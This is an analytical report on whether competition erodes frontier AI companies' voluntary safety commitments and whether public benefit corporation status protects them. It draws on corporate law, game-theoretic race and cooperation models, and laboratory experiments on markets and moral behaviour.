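# Competition, voluntary commitments and public benefit corporation status at frontier AI companies

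## Background: the companies, their promises and their legal forms

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Most of them have publicly promised to limit the harm their models could do. Two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI, are public benefit corporations (PBCs): for-profit companies whose charters name a public benefit that directors must balance against shareholders' financial interests. This raises two questions. Does competition lead developers to weaken, drop or fail to keep their promises over time? And does PBC status, alone or with a trust or foundation that controls the board, change what a company does?

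Whether competition erodes companies' promises and whether PBC status helps protect them are separate questions. Competition could erode promises at a company with any charter, because a PBC needs customers, researchers and capital as much as its rivals do. In February 2026 Anthropic, a PBC, dropped a pledge to pause development if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research. Semafor, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported one executive's explanation that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". This is evidence about the effect of competition but little evidence about the effect of PBC status, since an ordinary corporation in Anthropic's position might have dropped the pledge sooner, or never made it.

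Legal form could matter even if the companies kept all their promises. Before Anthropic's IPO, Axios suggested in *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) that PBC status could lead some investors to discount the stock, which would make it more expensive for the company to raise capital.

Competition for capital can shape a company's legal form. In *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission*, OpenAI said it planned to become a PBC because it needed more money than it had imagined, from investors who wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". OpenAI adopted the PBC form to move closer to an ordinary company structure, whereas Anthropic adopted it as a restraint.

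### The developers and their legal forms

The table shows the position in late 2026. A "mission guardian" here means a person or body that investors do not choose and that can override them for the sake of the company's mission.

| Developer | Company | Legal form | Mission guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Anthropic, PBC | Delaware PBC | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Group PBC | Delaware PBC | OpenAI Foundation |
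| Google DeepMind | Part of Google, which belongs to Alphabet | Ordinary corporation | None |
| Meta's AI unit | Meta Platforms | Ordinary corporation | None |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX | Ordinary Texas corporation | None |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud | Chinese companies | Ordinary for-profit companies | None |

Most of these entries match a list by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. The entry for xAI is newer because SpaceX acquired the company on February 2, 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

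The two PBCs give different kinds of bodies the power to choose directors. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares, the trust elects and removes the directors who will make up a majority of the board. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can replace them at any time. OpenAI's *Our structure* put the Foundation's stake at 26% as of October 2025 and Microsoft's at roughly 27%, with current and former employees and other investors holding the rest.

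Anthropic is also far larger than earlier PBCs on the stock market. On November 18, 2026, it priced an offering of 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion (Anthropic, 2026). The Irish Times described it as set to become the most valuable company with PBC status (*After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?*, 2026). Other PBCs include the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software developer Veeva Systems (Associated Press, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, ABC News, 2026). Evidence from these smaller companies may not apply to one that needs tens of billions of dollars from investors.

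### What the companies have promised

In this report, a voluntary commitment is a public promise to limit harm that a company makes without being legally required to. These commitments range from joint declarations with governments to rules that a single company writes for itself. Breaking one can still have legal consequences. In the United States, for example, the Federal Trade Commission can treat a company's false public claims about its own conduct as a deceptive practice.

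In July 2023, seven companies signed the White House commitments, an early joint declaration. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Davis Wright Tremaine, *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, 2023). Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, joined in September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023).

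The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the full text of the eight commitments. Companies agreed to red-team their models (have people attack them to find flaws), protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and publish a report on each significant new model. Commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues, so a company that drops a commitment after such regulation takes effect has not broken it.

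Some of these commitments are much more precise than others. An outsider can check whether a company published a report with a new model far more easily than whether it "prioritized" research on societal risks, another of the eight. Any count of kept and broken promises will therefore be weighted toward the specific ones.

In May 2024 sixteen companies made a stronger promise at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments. The signatories included Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and one Chinese developer, Zhipu (now Z.ai). *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) required each company to publish a safety framework explaining which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards it applies when it finds them. Each company also had to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. In the extreme case, it promised "not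 to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds.

The Seoul text contains no exception for a company whose rivals press ahead. But it lets companies set their own thresholds, with input from governments and others, and change their approach over time if they explain the change publicly. A company could therefore raise a threshold and still comply with the wording, although the promise would then protect the public less.

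Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, predates the Seoul summit. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version, from September 2023, defined capability levels and the safeguards required for each. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. When Anthropic (2026) released the third major version in February 2026, it still called the policy a "voluntary framework". The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions by July 2026, five of them from that year. Frequent revision could mean either learning or retreat, so a fair assessment has to look at what each revision changed.

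Some frameworks contain a competitor clause, which lets a company relax its own safeguards if a rival proceeds without comparable ones. OpenAI added one to its framework in April 2025. A company that invokes such a clause does not break its published policy, but this report still counts the result as erosion because competition has lowered the company's safeguards.

Frameworks are also becoming less voluntary. According to GovAI's analysis, they are a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. California now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, but leaves them considerable freedom over its contents.

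Limits on military use are a different sort of promise, because they commit a company to turning away a customer. In June 2018, after employees protested against its work analyzing drone footage for the Pentagon, Google published AI principles that listed weapons among the applications it would not pursue. The lost revenue from such a promise is unusually easy to see, because the contract has a known value and a competitor can take it.

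### Some basic company law

The case for any of these promises rests on the idea of an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction that causes it. If a criminal uses an AI model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients bear most of the damage, and the developer and its paying customers bear little. A developer that works to prevent such attacks pays the full cost but receives only part of the benefit. Its rivals can skip the expense and charge less.

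Whether directors may spend shareholders' money in this way depends on their fiduciary duties, the legal duties of people who manage something on behalf of others. Directors must inform themselves before deciding (the duty of care) and put the company's interests ahead of their own (the duty of loyalty). Shareholder primacy is the view that they must run the company for the financial benefit of its shareholders. Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, broadly follows this view for ordinary corporations.

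In practice, the business judgment rule gives directors considerable discretion. Under this doctrine, courts do not second-guess a decision that directors made in good faith, on adequate information and without a conflict of interest, even if the decision lost money. The directors of an ordinary corporation can therefore delay a model for more testing or refuse a weapons contract, provided they can plausibly connect the choice to the company's long-term interests. Avoiding a scandal or retaining a researcher would usually be enough. Company law does not force Google or Meta to break a promise as soon as keeping it becomes expensive.

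The main exception is the sale of the company. When directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation sell control for cash, they must seek the best price reasonably available. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the Associated Press the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Gadinis argued that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing an offer so far above their advisers' valuation, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum. A PBC's directors could have weighed the public's interest against the price. The two legal forms therefore differ most clearly in a takeover, and less clearly in decisions about when to release a model, where most safety promises apply.

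### PBCs, benefit corporations, B Corps and nonprofits

A Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) has shareholders and can pay them dividends like any other company. Its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the specific public benefit in its charter. Anthropic's charter commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. OpenAI Group shares the OpenAI Foundation's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

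Accounts differ on how much the public benefit corporation form demands. In its share filing, Anthropic told investors that it is "required to balance" the three interests. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's earlier *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) says only that the form "allows" the board to pursue all three at once. Directors who are only permitted to do this may go on behaving exactly as ordinary directors would. Even directors with a duty to balance must decide how much weight to give each interest.

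Many other states have a similar form called the "benefit corporation". Their statutes mostly follow a model law that requires a general public benefit, meaning a positive effect on society and the environment as a whole. Delaware requires a specific public benefit instead. xAI adopted a general purpose during its roughly one year as a Nevada benefit corporation. According to the Future of Life Institute, that purpose was "to create a material positive impact on society and the environment", with no mention of AI.

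"B Corp" is a certification that B Lab, a private nonprofit, awards to companies that meet its social and environmental standards and pay its fees. It is not a legal form, and a company can be a PBC without it.

A nonprofit has no shareholders and cannot distribute any surplus it earns to owners. State attorneys general can go to court to hold a charity to its stated purpose. (California calls its charities "nonprofit public benefit corporations", but they are not PBCs.) OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 that capped investors' returns. In October 2025 it turned that subsidiary into a PBC with ordinary stock, after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. PBC status alone would not have given those officials the same role.

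Musk, an early donor, sued OpenAI for allegedly breaking a promise to remain a nonprofit. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial* (2026). The verdict therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had ever made such a binding promise.

### What would count as evidence

A promise that a company can keep without sacrifice is weak evidence on either question. A company that publishes a safety report because customers want one would do so under any charter and any degree of competition. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that the real test for Anthropic comes when public benefit "becomes costly". The useful cases are those where a company had to delay a finished model, give up a contract or spend scarce computing power on safeguards.

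To blame competition for a broken promise, one also needs to show that a rival gained, or stood to gain, from ignoring it. Companies may revise their policies for other reasons, such as researchers finding that a test does not work or a government demanding something different. An executive's own explanation helps, but a company that simply wanted to move faster might also cite pressure from competitors. A change that closely followed a rival's release or a loss of customers to a less careful firm would be stronger evidence.

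The most difficult part is working out what the company would have done without a PBC charter. People who choose one may already be more cautious than their competitors, and that caution would then explain both the charter and the conduct. Only two of the main frontier developers are PBCs, and each has a different mission guardian. Founders' voting power is a further complication. SpaceX expected Musk to hold about 82.4% of its votes after its share offering. Under the arrangement in Anthropic's filing, a company controlled by Anthropic's co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, though not on the directors whom the trust elects. Comparing safety practices at xAI and Anthropic would therefore partly mean comparing their founders.

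## Economic models: when competition punishes responsible firms

Economists have argued for decades over whether a company can afford to behave more responsibly than its competitors. The pessimistic argument runs as follows:

1. Responsible behavior costs a company money, time or sales.
2. Customers and investors will not pay extra for it.
3. Rivals that skip it can therefore charge less, move faster or earn more.
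4. Responsible companies then shrink, fall to a takeover, or give in and copy their rivals.

If all four steps of the argument hold, a developer would weaken its voluntary commitments, or lose its place at the frontier to a company that had made none, even if the people running it were sincere and no one was greedy.

### Friedman, Reich and Shleifer

The economist Milton Friedman made an early version of the argument that competition punishes responsible firms in *A Friedman doctrine* (1970). He expected that if an executive spent a company's money on social goals, stockholders would fire the executive, and customers and employees would leave for companies "less scrupulous in exercising their social responsibilities". Friedman approved of this. He thought that such executives were in effect taxing other people without a political mandate, and that competition rightly limited them to doing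 good at their own expense.

Friedman made an exception for owners who want something other than profit. If a group sets up a corporation to run a hospital or a school, the manager answers to the group for providing that service. His principled objection is therefore weaker against a PBC, whose investors buy shares knowing that the charter names a public benefit. His prediction about customers and employees applies to a PBC as much as to any other company.

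According to Lewis's (2008) review of *Supercapitalism*, Robert Reich, a former U.S. labor secretary, once believed that social responsibility and profit converged. He had changed his mind by the time he published the book in 2007. When Dissent asked him in *Supercapitalism and its Discontents* what distinguished the new economy from the old one, he answered "intense competition". In the 1950s and 1960s, two to four large companies dominated many American industries and could afford to be generous. Global competition ended that. Carnegie Council's *Supercapitalism* (2007), which introduces a talk by Reich, describes the result as good for consumers and investors but bad for democracy.

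Reich concluded that reformers should stop appealing to companies' consciences and work on passing laws. *The Monster of Supercapitalism*, a reply to the book, rejects this, arguing that business, law and democracy all depend on morality. Frontier AI also doesn't fit Reich's history well, since a few companies dominate the industry but still compete hard.

Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, proposes a reason why an owner who sincerely prefers to behave well would stop, which neither Friedman nor Reich explains. He treats ethical conduct as a normal good, something people buy more of as they get richer. Suppose a shoe manufacturer dislikes child labor but its competitors use it. Their lower costs push down the market price of shoes, which reduces the manufacturer's income. With less money, the manufacturer is willing to give up less for the sake of principle,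 and may start hiring children too.

Shleifer, a Harvard economist, also applied the argument to competition for capital. During the technology bubble, companies that exaggerated their earnings could raise money more cheaply, and some young companies might not have survived without exaggerating. This version fits frontier developers more closely, since they compete for investors as well as customers.

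Shleifer argued that companies with comfortable profits can afford to behave better. Protesters could influence Nike because its brand let it charge well above cost, but they had little influence over a subcontractor with thin margins. Shleifer also expected competition to improve behavior in the long run, because it makes societies richer, and richer societies demand higher standards. But later improvement would not undo irreversible harm that had already occurred.

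### A two-firm example

Suppose two firms each earn 100, and a safeguard costs each of them 10. If one firm drops the safeguard while the other keeps it, the first takes 25 of business from the second. Each firm that drops the safeguard also creates a risk of scandal and tighter regulation for the whole industry, at an expected cost of 15 to itself and 15 to the other firm. The table gives the first firm's earnings, then the second firm's.

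| | Second firm keeps it | Second firm drops it |
|---|---|---|
| **First firm keeps it** | 90, 90 | 50, 110 |
| **First firm drops it** | 110, 50 | 70, 70 |

Both firms earn more if both keep the safeguard (90 each) than if both drop it (70 each). But whatever the other firm does, each earns 20 more by dropping it, making 110 instead of 90 if the other keeps it, or 70 instead of 50 if the other drops it. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A firm that drops the safeguard saves 10, gains (or avoids losing) 25 of business, and bears 15 of extra backlash. It ignores the 15 of backlash that it causes its rival.

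If dropping the safeguard costs a firm more than 20, whether through a fine or through customers who leave in disgust, both firms keep it out of self-interest. For example, if the cost is 25, a firm that drops the safeguard alone earns 85, compared with 90 if it keeps it, and a firm that follows its rival in dropping it earns 45, compared with 50 if it keeps it.

The table covers only the two firms. Suppose each firm that drops the safeguard also does 200 of harm to outsiders. That harm is ten times the 20 the firm gains, but a director who cares only about profit will still drop the safeguard. A director who gives a unit of harm to outsiders more than 0.1 times the weight of a unit of profit will keep it, because 0.1 × 200 = 20.

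Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, derived the general rule. A decision-maker chooses the clean option over the dirty one if

weight on harm > (dirty profit − clean profit) ÷ damage.

The threshold is low when the harm is large compared with the profit at stake. On this view, a director does not need to be exceptionally altruistic to keep an important safeguard.

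But a director who cares about outsiders can prevent only the harm from their own firm. If the rival's director is indifferent to outsiders, the rival still drops the safeguard. The firm that keeps it earns 50 and the rival earns 110. Outsiders suffer 200 of harm, compared with 400 if both firms had dropped the safeguard.

Even this improvement depends on the rival causing no extra harm when it gains customers. If serving them causes another 100 of harm, the caring firm's restraint prevents only 100 on balance, and the weight needed to justify restraint doubles to 0.2. If the rival's extra harm reached 200, restraint would prevent no harm on balance, and the argument that someone else would do it anyway would be correct.

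### Amoral drift

A company that earns 50 when it could earn 70 without its scruples is an attractive target for a buyer who does not share them. Oliver Hart of Harvard and Luigi Zingales of the University of Chicago used this to explain what they called amoral drift, which can occur even if most shareholders would vote for the responsible choice.

They assumed that people put some weight on harm to others, but only when they feel responsible for it. Take their example of a company that can make $100 cleanly, or $150 while causing $60 of pollution. A shareholder whose weight on harm exceeds 5/6 would vote for the clean option. The same shareholder would sell to a polluter. Their argument works like this (the bidder's prices are added here for illustration):

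1. Investors expect the board to choose the clean option, so the company's shares are worth $100 in total.
2. A bidder who cares only about money offers to buy any shares at a price that values the company at $120. The bidder announces that, after gaining a majority, it will force the remaining shareholders to sell at a price that values the company at $110.
3. Each shareholder owns too little to decide the outcome. If the bid fails, those who sold can buy their shares back for less than they received. If it succeeds, they have avoided the lower price. Either way, selling is better.
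4. Nobody feels responsible for the result, because no single sale changes it. Everyone sells.
5. The bidder switches the company to the dirty option and owns something worth $150 for at most $120.

The process does not work in reverse. A public-spirited bidder would have to pay $150 for the polluting company and, after cleaning it up, would own a company worth $100. Every shareholder who dislikes pollution would prefer someone else to take that $50 loss. Takeovers therefore tend to make companies dirtier, whereas a shareholder vote can favor either the clean or the polluting option.

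Hart and Zingales pointed out that this kind of unrestricted takeover is "a thing of the past" in the United States. Delaware courts have made it very difficult to force out remaining shareholders at a much lower price. Many companies also have a poison pill, a defense that in effect requires a hostile bidder to first win a shareholder vote, in which shareholders who care about harm can reject the bid. The result also depends on shareholders judging actions by their consequences. Shareholders who followed Kant's rule of acting as they would want everyone to act would behave differently, according to ProMarket's summary of the paper.

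Hart and Zingales thought that directors were wrong to believe the law requires them to maximize the share price, and that some drift could persist because of this belief. A founder who wants to prevent drift can, for example, use shares with extra votes, a board that chooses its own successors, or a charitable foundation that owns a large block of stock. Hart and Zingales had doubts about benefit corporations because the business judgment rule already defeats most lawsuits against ordinary directors, and they expected suits for neglecting a mission to be even harder to win.

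The takeover mechanism applies only to a limited extent to the leading AI companies. A hostile bidder can't gain control of Anthropic's or OpenAI's board by buying shares on the stock market while a trust or foundation chooses most of the directors, and Musk's votes protect SpaceX from unwanted buyers. If these companies drift, the pressure probably comes from elsewhere. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, points to "superstakeholders", such as employees and suppliers with large stakes in future profits.

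### Racing to build AI first

In the two-firm example, outsiders bear most of the harm, so a selfish firm has reason to neglect it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race in which a disaster would hurt the developers as much as anyone, and finds that developers might still cut safety.

In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

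A team receives a payoff of 1 if it builds a safe AI and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If another team builds a safe AI, it receives 1 − *e*, where *e*, or "enmity", measures how much the teams mind losing to each other. They do not care who wins when *e* = 0, and they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

Consider first the case where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of losing is worth the safety level times the enmity. On the other side, the team has made its AI more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is one case in *n* if there are *n* teams. The gain and the loss balance when

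safety = μ ÷ (*e* × *n*),

up to a maximum of 1. Safety falls as teams dislike each other more. It also falls as more teams join, because a team that was unlikely to win has less to lose from being reckless. Safety rises with μ, since skimping on precautions makes less difference when skill dominates the race.

The race is more dangerous with information than without it. The table below applies the paper's formulas to a race with maximum enmity (*e* = 1) and μ = 2, meaning the largest possible difference in capability counts twice as much as giving up all precautions.

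| What the teams know | Risk of disaster, two teams | Risk of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

When the teams know everyone's capability, the leader only needs to move fast enough to stay ahead of the second-place team. Its safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so two evenly matched teams will take almost no precautions. Frontier developers publish benchmark results with their new models, so they are probably closer to this case than to ignorance.

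Adding teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability. In that case weak teams take the greatest risks, and a larger field makes a weak team less likely to win. With *e* = 0.5 and μ = 4, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five. Armstrong and colleagues still considered merging teams and reducing enmity generally more useful.

The model assumes a single race with one winner. Real developers release AI systems repeatedly, and a company that comes second one year may come first the next. The percentages therefore don't estimate the actual probability of an AI disaster. The model does show that fear of disaster is not enough to keep competitors careful, even when all of them share it.

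### Conditions for cooperation

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, treated a race to the bottom on safety as one of several possible scenarios. The first company to market does not always win, because latecomers can copy its research, learn from its mistakes and wait for clearer regulation. The race may also have no end, in which case companies interact repeatedly as they compete to stay ahead.

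Their explanation of the problem was close to the two-firm example. In OpenAI's own summary of the paper, many companies would prefer to compete on safe systems but believe they "can't afford to". Askell and colleagues identified five factors that make a company more likely to invest in safety when its rivals face the same choice:

- It trusts its rivals to do the same.
- It gains a lot if everyone cooperates.
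- It loses little if it cooperates and others do not.
- It gains little by exploiting rivals that cooperate.
- It loses a lot if nobody cooperates.

Trust has no effect in the original two-firm example, because dropping the safeguard earns a firm an extra 20 whatever its rival does. Trust becomes decisive if customers punish a firm that drops the safeguard alone, costing it 30, but accept the lower standard if both firms drop it. A firm that drops the safeguard alone then earns 80, less than the 90 it would earn by keeping it. But if its rival drops the safeguard, a firm earns 70 by following and only 50 by holding out. Each firm will therefore keep the safeguard only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do so. Two well-meaning firms could both drop the safeguard just because each doubts that the other will keep it.

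Repeated competition can also help. Suppose the firms in the original example compete every year, and each will drop the safeguard permanently if the other ever does. A firm that drops it first gains 20 this year but loses 20 in every later year, so it will keep the safeguard if it values next year's earnings more than half as much as this year's. This works only if each firm quickly notices when the other cheats. A secret reduction in testing is much harder to notice than a price cut, and Askell and colleagues acknowledged that companies may be unable to tell whether a rival is honoring an agreement.

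"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" proposes four strategies: correcting false beliefs about AI development, collaborating on shared research problems, opening development to more oversight, and rewarding companies that meet safety standards. It also cites OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did, though OpenAI would judge whether a project qualified. In the race model's terms, the promise was an attempt to reduce enmity.

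This work suggests a more sympathetic interpretation of competitor clauses. A developer that promises to hold back only while its rivals do limits its losses if they refuse to cooperate, which may make it willing to promise more. But once a single company defects, every developer with such a clause can abandon its promise.

### When competition makes no difference

Most models so far suggest that fiercer competition leads firms to behave worse. One exception is *The Morality of Markets* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 2023), which showed that under fairly broad conditions fiercer competition has no effect on their behavior.

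In their model, a company chooses both a price and an ethical standard. Suppose that a safeguard costs a developer $1 per customer to run, and that customers value the product $1 less because the AI refuses more requests. The developer can keep its customers by cutting its price by $1, which brings the total cost of the safeguard to $2 per customer. If the developer would give up $3 of profit per customer to prevent the harm, it will keep the safeguard, however many customers it has and however easily they could switch to a rival.

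In general, the company raises its standard until

*αW*′ = *c*′ + *φ*′.

Here *α* is the weight the company places on social welfare, and *W*′ is the welfare gained per unit sold from a slightly higher standard. The term *c*′ is the extra production cost, and *φ*′ is how much less customers value the product. The formula does not include the number of customers or their readiness to switch, so it does not depend on the strength of competition.

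When competition intensifies, a high standard drives away more customers, but each lost customer is worth less because competition has lowered the profit on every sale. The usual intuition overlooks this second effect. The two effects cancel exactly if the company can change its prices freely, the cost of the higher standard rises in proportion to sales, and the company cares about harm in proportion to how much it sells.

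Hart and Zingales found a similar effect in a simpler setting. Suppose a firm can make 10 units at a cost of 8 each by clean methods or 6 each by dirty ones. At a price of 10, switching to dirty methods raises its profit from 20 to 40. If competition pushes the price down to 7, the clean method loses money, so the firm must either close and earn nothing or use dirty methods and earn 10. The gain from dirty methods has fallen from 20 to 10, so a shareholder needs to care only half as much about harm to refuse it. But refusing now means closing the firm, and Hart and Zingales noted that managers and workers might choose survival.

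Dewatripont and Tirole identified two situations in which their result fails. The first is when prices are fixed. A company that cannot compensate customers with a lower price can compete only through what it offers, so competition pushes standards down if customers prefer lower standards and up if they prefer higher ones. Free versions of chatbots resemble this case, since a developer cannot easily charge less than nothing but can make the product faster or more permissive.

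The second is when a company would lose money by keeping its ethical standards. In the safeguard example, a developer that earns $10 per customer before paying for the safeguard can easily afford the $2. If competition has reduced that margin to $1, it would lose $1 on every customer and have to lower its standards unless somebody covered the loss. Nonprofits face the same limit. When competition is very intense and customers do not favor ethical suppliers, all companies end up near the standard of the least ethical profit-making one. This can happen even in a market of nonprofits if a single such company enters.

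Competition eliminates only the companies' own ethics in this way. Workers who accept lower pay to work for a responsible company reduce its costs, as do investors who accept lower returns, so their preferences still matter however strong competition is. Dewatripont and Tirole concluded that governments should not weaken competition to make markets more moral. They recommended looking at transparency, board composition and legal forms such as the benefit corporation.

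Dewatripont and Tirole's condition that the cost of ethical conduct scales with sales fits frontier AI poorly. Testing a model for dangerous capabilities costs roughly the same whether ten thousand people use it or a hundred million, so a company with fewer customers spreads that cost over fewer sales. Their more general formula then implies that competition can lower standards by dividing the market among more companies. Their original result is more plausible for safeguards whose costs scale with use, such as monitoring each conversation for misuse. Competition could therefore erode some of a developer's commitments while leaving others intact. Thanassoulis (2023), who modeled misconduct in markets with few and many firms, likewise distinguished between types of ethical problem.

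### Do the premises hold for AI developers?

These models reach different conclusions because they start from different assumptions, and each conclusion follows if its assumptions are true. The models can show which facts matter, such as how many customers would leave or how large a company's lead is, but not what those facts are. The four-step argument fails if customers, investors, employees or courts make responsibility profitable, or if a company is far enough ahead to act responsibly without losing its lead.

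Customers will often pay for safety when they are the ones at risk. A bank has good reason to choose an AI system that does not leak its clients' data, but much less reason to pay for safeguards that stop strangers from building weapons. Askell and colleagues also argued that customers have trouble judging the safety of complex AI systems, and that waiting to see which ones fail is a poor way to find out when a failure could be catastrophic. Companies are therefore likely to face more market pressure to keep promises about reliability and security than promises about rare disasters.

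Some investors also care about more than money. Hart and Zingales observed in *The New Corporate Governance* that shareholders sometimes push companies to take actions that may reduce their market value. This contradicts the strictest version of the second premise. But a frontier developer has to raise enormous sums, and the investors who will accept a lower return may not have enough money. OpenAI said it became a PBC because investors wanted more conventional equity, which suggests that it could no longer raise enough from investors willing to accept less.

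Employees may have more influence, because skilled AI researchers are scarce and can easily find other jobs. In the two-firm example, a firm would keep the safeguard if dropping it led to resignations that cost more than 20. Askell and colleagues noted that technology workers had already shown strong concern about the effects of what they built. But Friedman's warning also applies to employees, who can leave a responsible company for one that pays better. Staff who own shares have a financial reason to want fast growth, whatever they think of the company's safeguards.

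Liability can deter a firm even if courts make it pay for only part of the harm it causes. If dropping a safeguard gains the firm 20 and causes 200 of harm, liability deters it as long as it has to pay for slightly more than a tenth of the harm on average. That seems achievable for ordinary accidents. It is much harder for catastrophes, because a company cannot pay out more than it has. Suppose the 200 is the expected harm from a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that does 200,000 of harm. If the company could pay at most 1,000 before going bankrupt, its expected liability is only 1, far below the 20 it gains by dropping the safeguard. Askell and colleagues added that some harms, such as a general loss of trust in online information, are too diffuse to trace to any one company.

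Pharmaceutical companies also profit from reaching the market early, but they do not compete by abandoning safety tests. According to Askell and colleagues, the most plausible reason is that liability, regulation and market pressure have together raised the lowest standard a company can get away with. In 2019, they judged these pressures to be weaker in AI. California, New York and the European Union have since passed laws on frontier models, so that judgment may now be too pessimistic for the practices those laws cover.

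A large lead should also make a developer more careful. In the two-firm example, dropping the safeguard is profitable only if it moves business worth more than 5 from one firm to the other, so a company whose customers would stay regardless has little to gain. In the race model, a leader facing teams with moderate enmity (*e* = 0.5) can maintain complete safety if its lead is at least 0.5, but only 20% safety if its lead is 0.1. The same reasoning predicts that a developer will cut its safeguards when rivals catch up, even if the values of the people running it have not changed. Anthropic's stated reason for dropping its pause pledge, that competitors were pressing ahead, fits this prediction.

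## Laboratory experiments on markets and moral behaviour

Most economic models of competition treat people's concern for others as fixed and predict how they will act on it. Experiments can test whether competition changes that concern. Experimenters decide at random who competes, so those who compete and those who don't start with the same scruples on average. Companies, by contrast, choose their own charters and markets. However, most participants in these experiments are students or online workers playing for small sums.

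### Mice, money and repetition

In *Morals and Markets*, Falk and Szech (2013) offered people money in exchange for the death of a mouse. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise have died, and the experimenters bought and cared for every mouse that participants saved. In the individual condition, participants chose between €10 and the life of a mouse. In the bilateral market, a buyer and a seller bargained over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they agreed.

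Of the 124 people who decided alone, 46% took money in exchange for having a mouse killed. Of the 36 sellers in the bilateral market, 72% agreed to this for €10 or less. People in a larger market with many buyers and sellers were also much more willing to have the mouse killed than people who decided alone, and the price of its life fell sharply. The setting made little difference when people traded morally neutral goods.

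*Social responsibility in market interaction*, by Irlenbusch and Saxler, quotes three reasons suggested by Falk and Szech: traders share the guilt, they learn from one another what is normal, and bargaining focuses their attention on money. A simpler possible explanation for the falling price is that, in a market with many sellers, those who care least about mice can offer the lowest prices and make the sales, even if nobody's values have changed.

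Breyer and Weimann (2013), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, argued that the results of the main comparison should be interpreted in exactly the opposite way. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, identified a flaw in that comparison. People in the individual condition decided once, whereas sellers traded for ten rounds. Falk and Szech classified each seller by the lowest price he or she accepted in any round, so sellers had ten chances to give in.

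To separate the two effects, Bartling and colleagues varied the market and the number of rounds independently. In their version, 404 students in Zurich could take up to 20 Swiss francs for themselves or have the experimenters donate 60 francs for a leprosy patient's surgery. This was clearly a moral choice, since 61 of 62 other people surveyed said most participants would call taking the money inappropriate. The table gives the share of students who would accept 10 francs or less to cancel the donation.

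| | One decision | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| **Individual choice** | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| **Bilateral market** | 41.8% | 74.5% |

The difference between the top left and bottom right cells almost exactly matches Falk and Szech's result. But the market made no significant difference when the number of rounds was the same, while repetition added about 30 percentage points with or without a market.

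Part of that increase comes from counting each person's worst round. When Bartling and colleagues used each person's median price instead, the ten-round figures fell to about 57%, still well above 41%. Many people changed their price between rounds. Of those in the individual condition who did, 42% would have accepted 10 francs or less in their most scrupulous round, and 89% in their least scrupulous. Bartling and colleagues suggested that people may treat a good deed in one round as a license for a bad one in another. A developer faces a similar temptation with every new model, even without a competitor, and a single lapse could be enough to cause harm.

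The bilateral market also lacks rival traders who could take the deal instead, so either trader can save the mouse, or pay for the surgery, by refusing to agree. These experiments are therefore better evidence about bargaining than about rivalry between companies.

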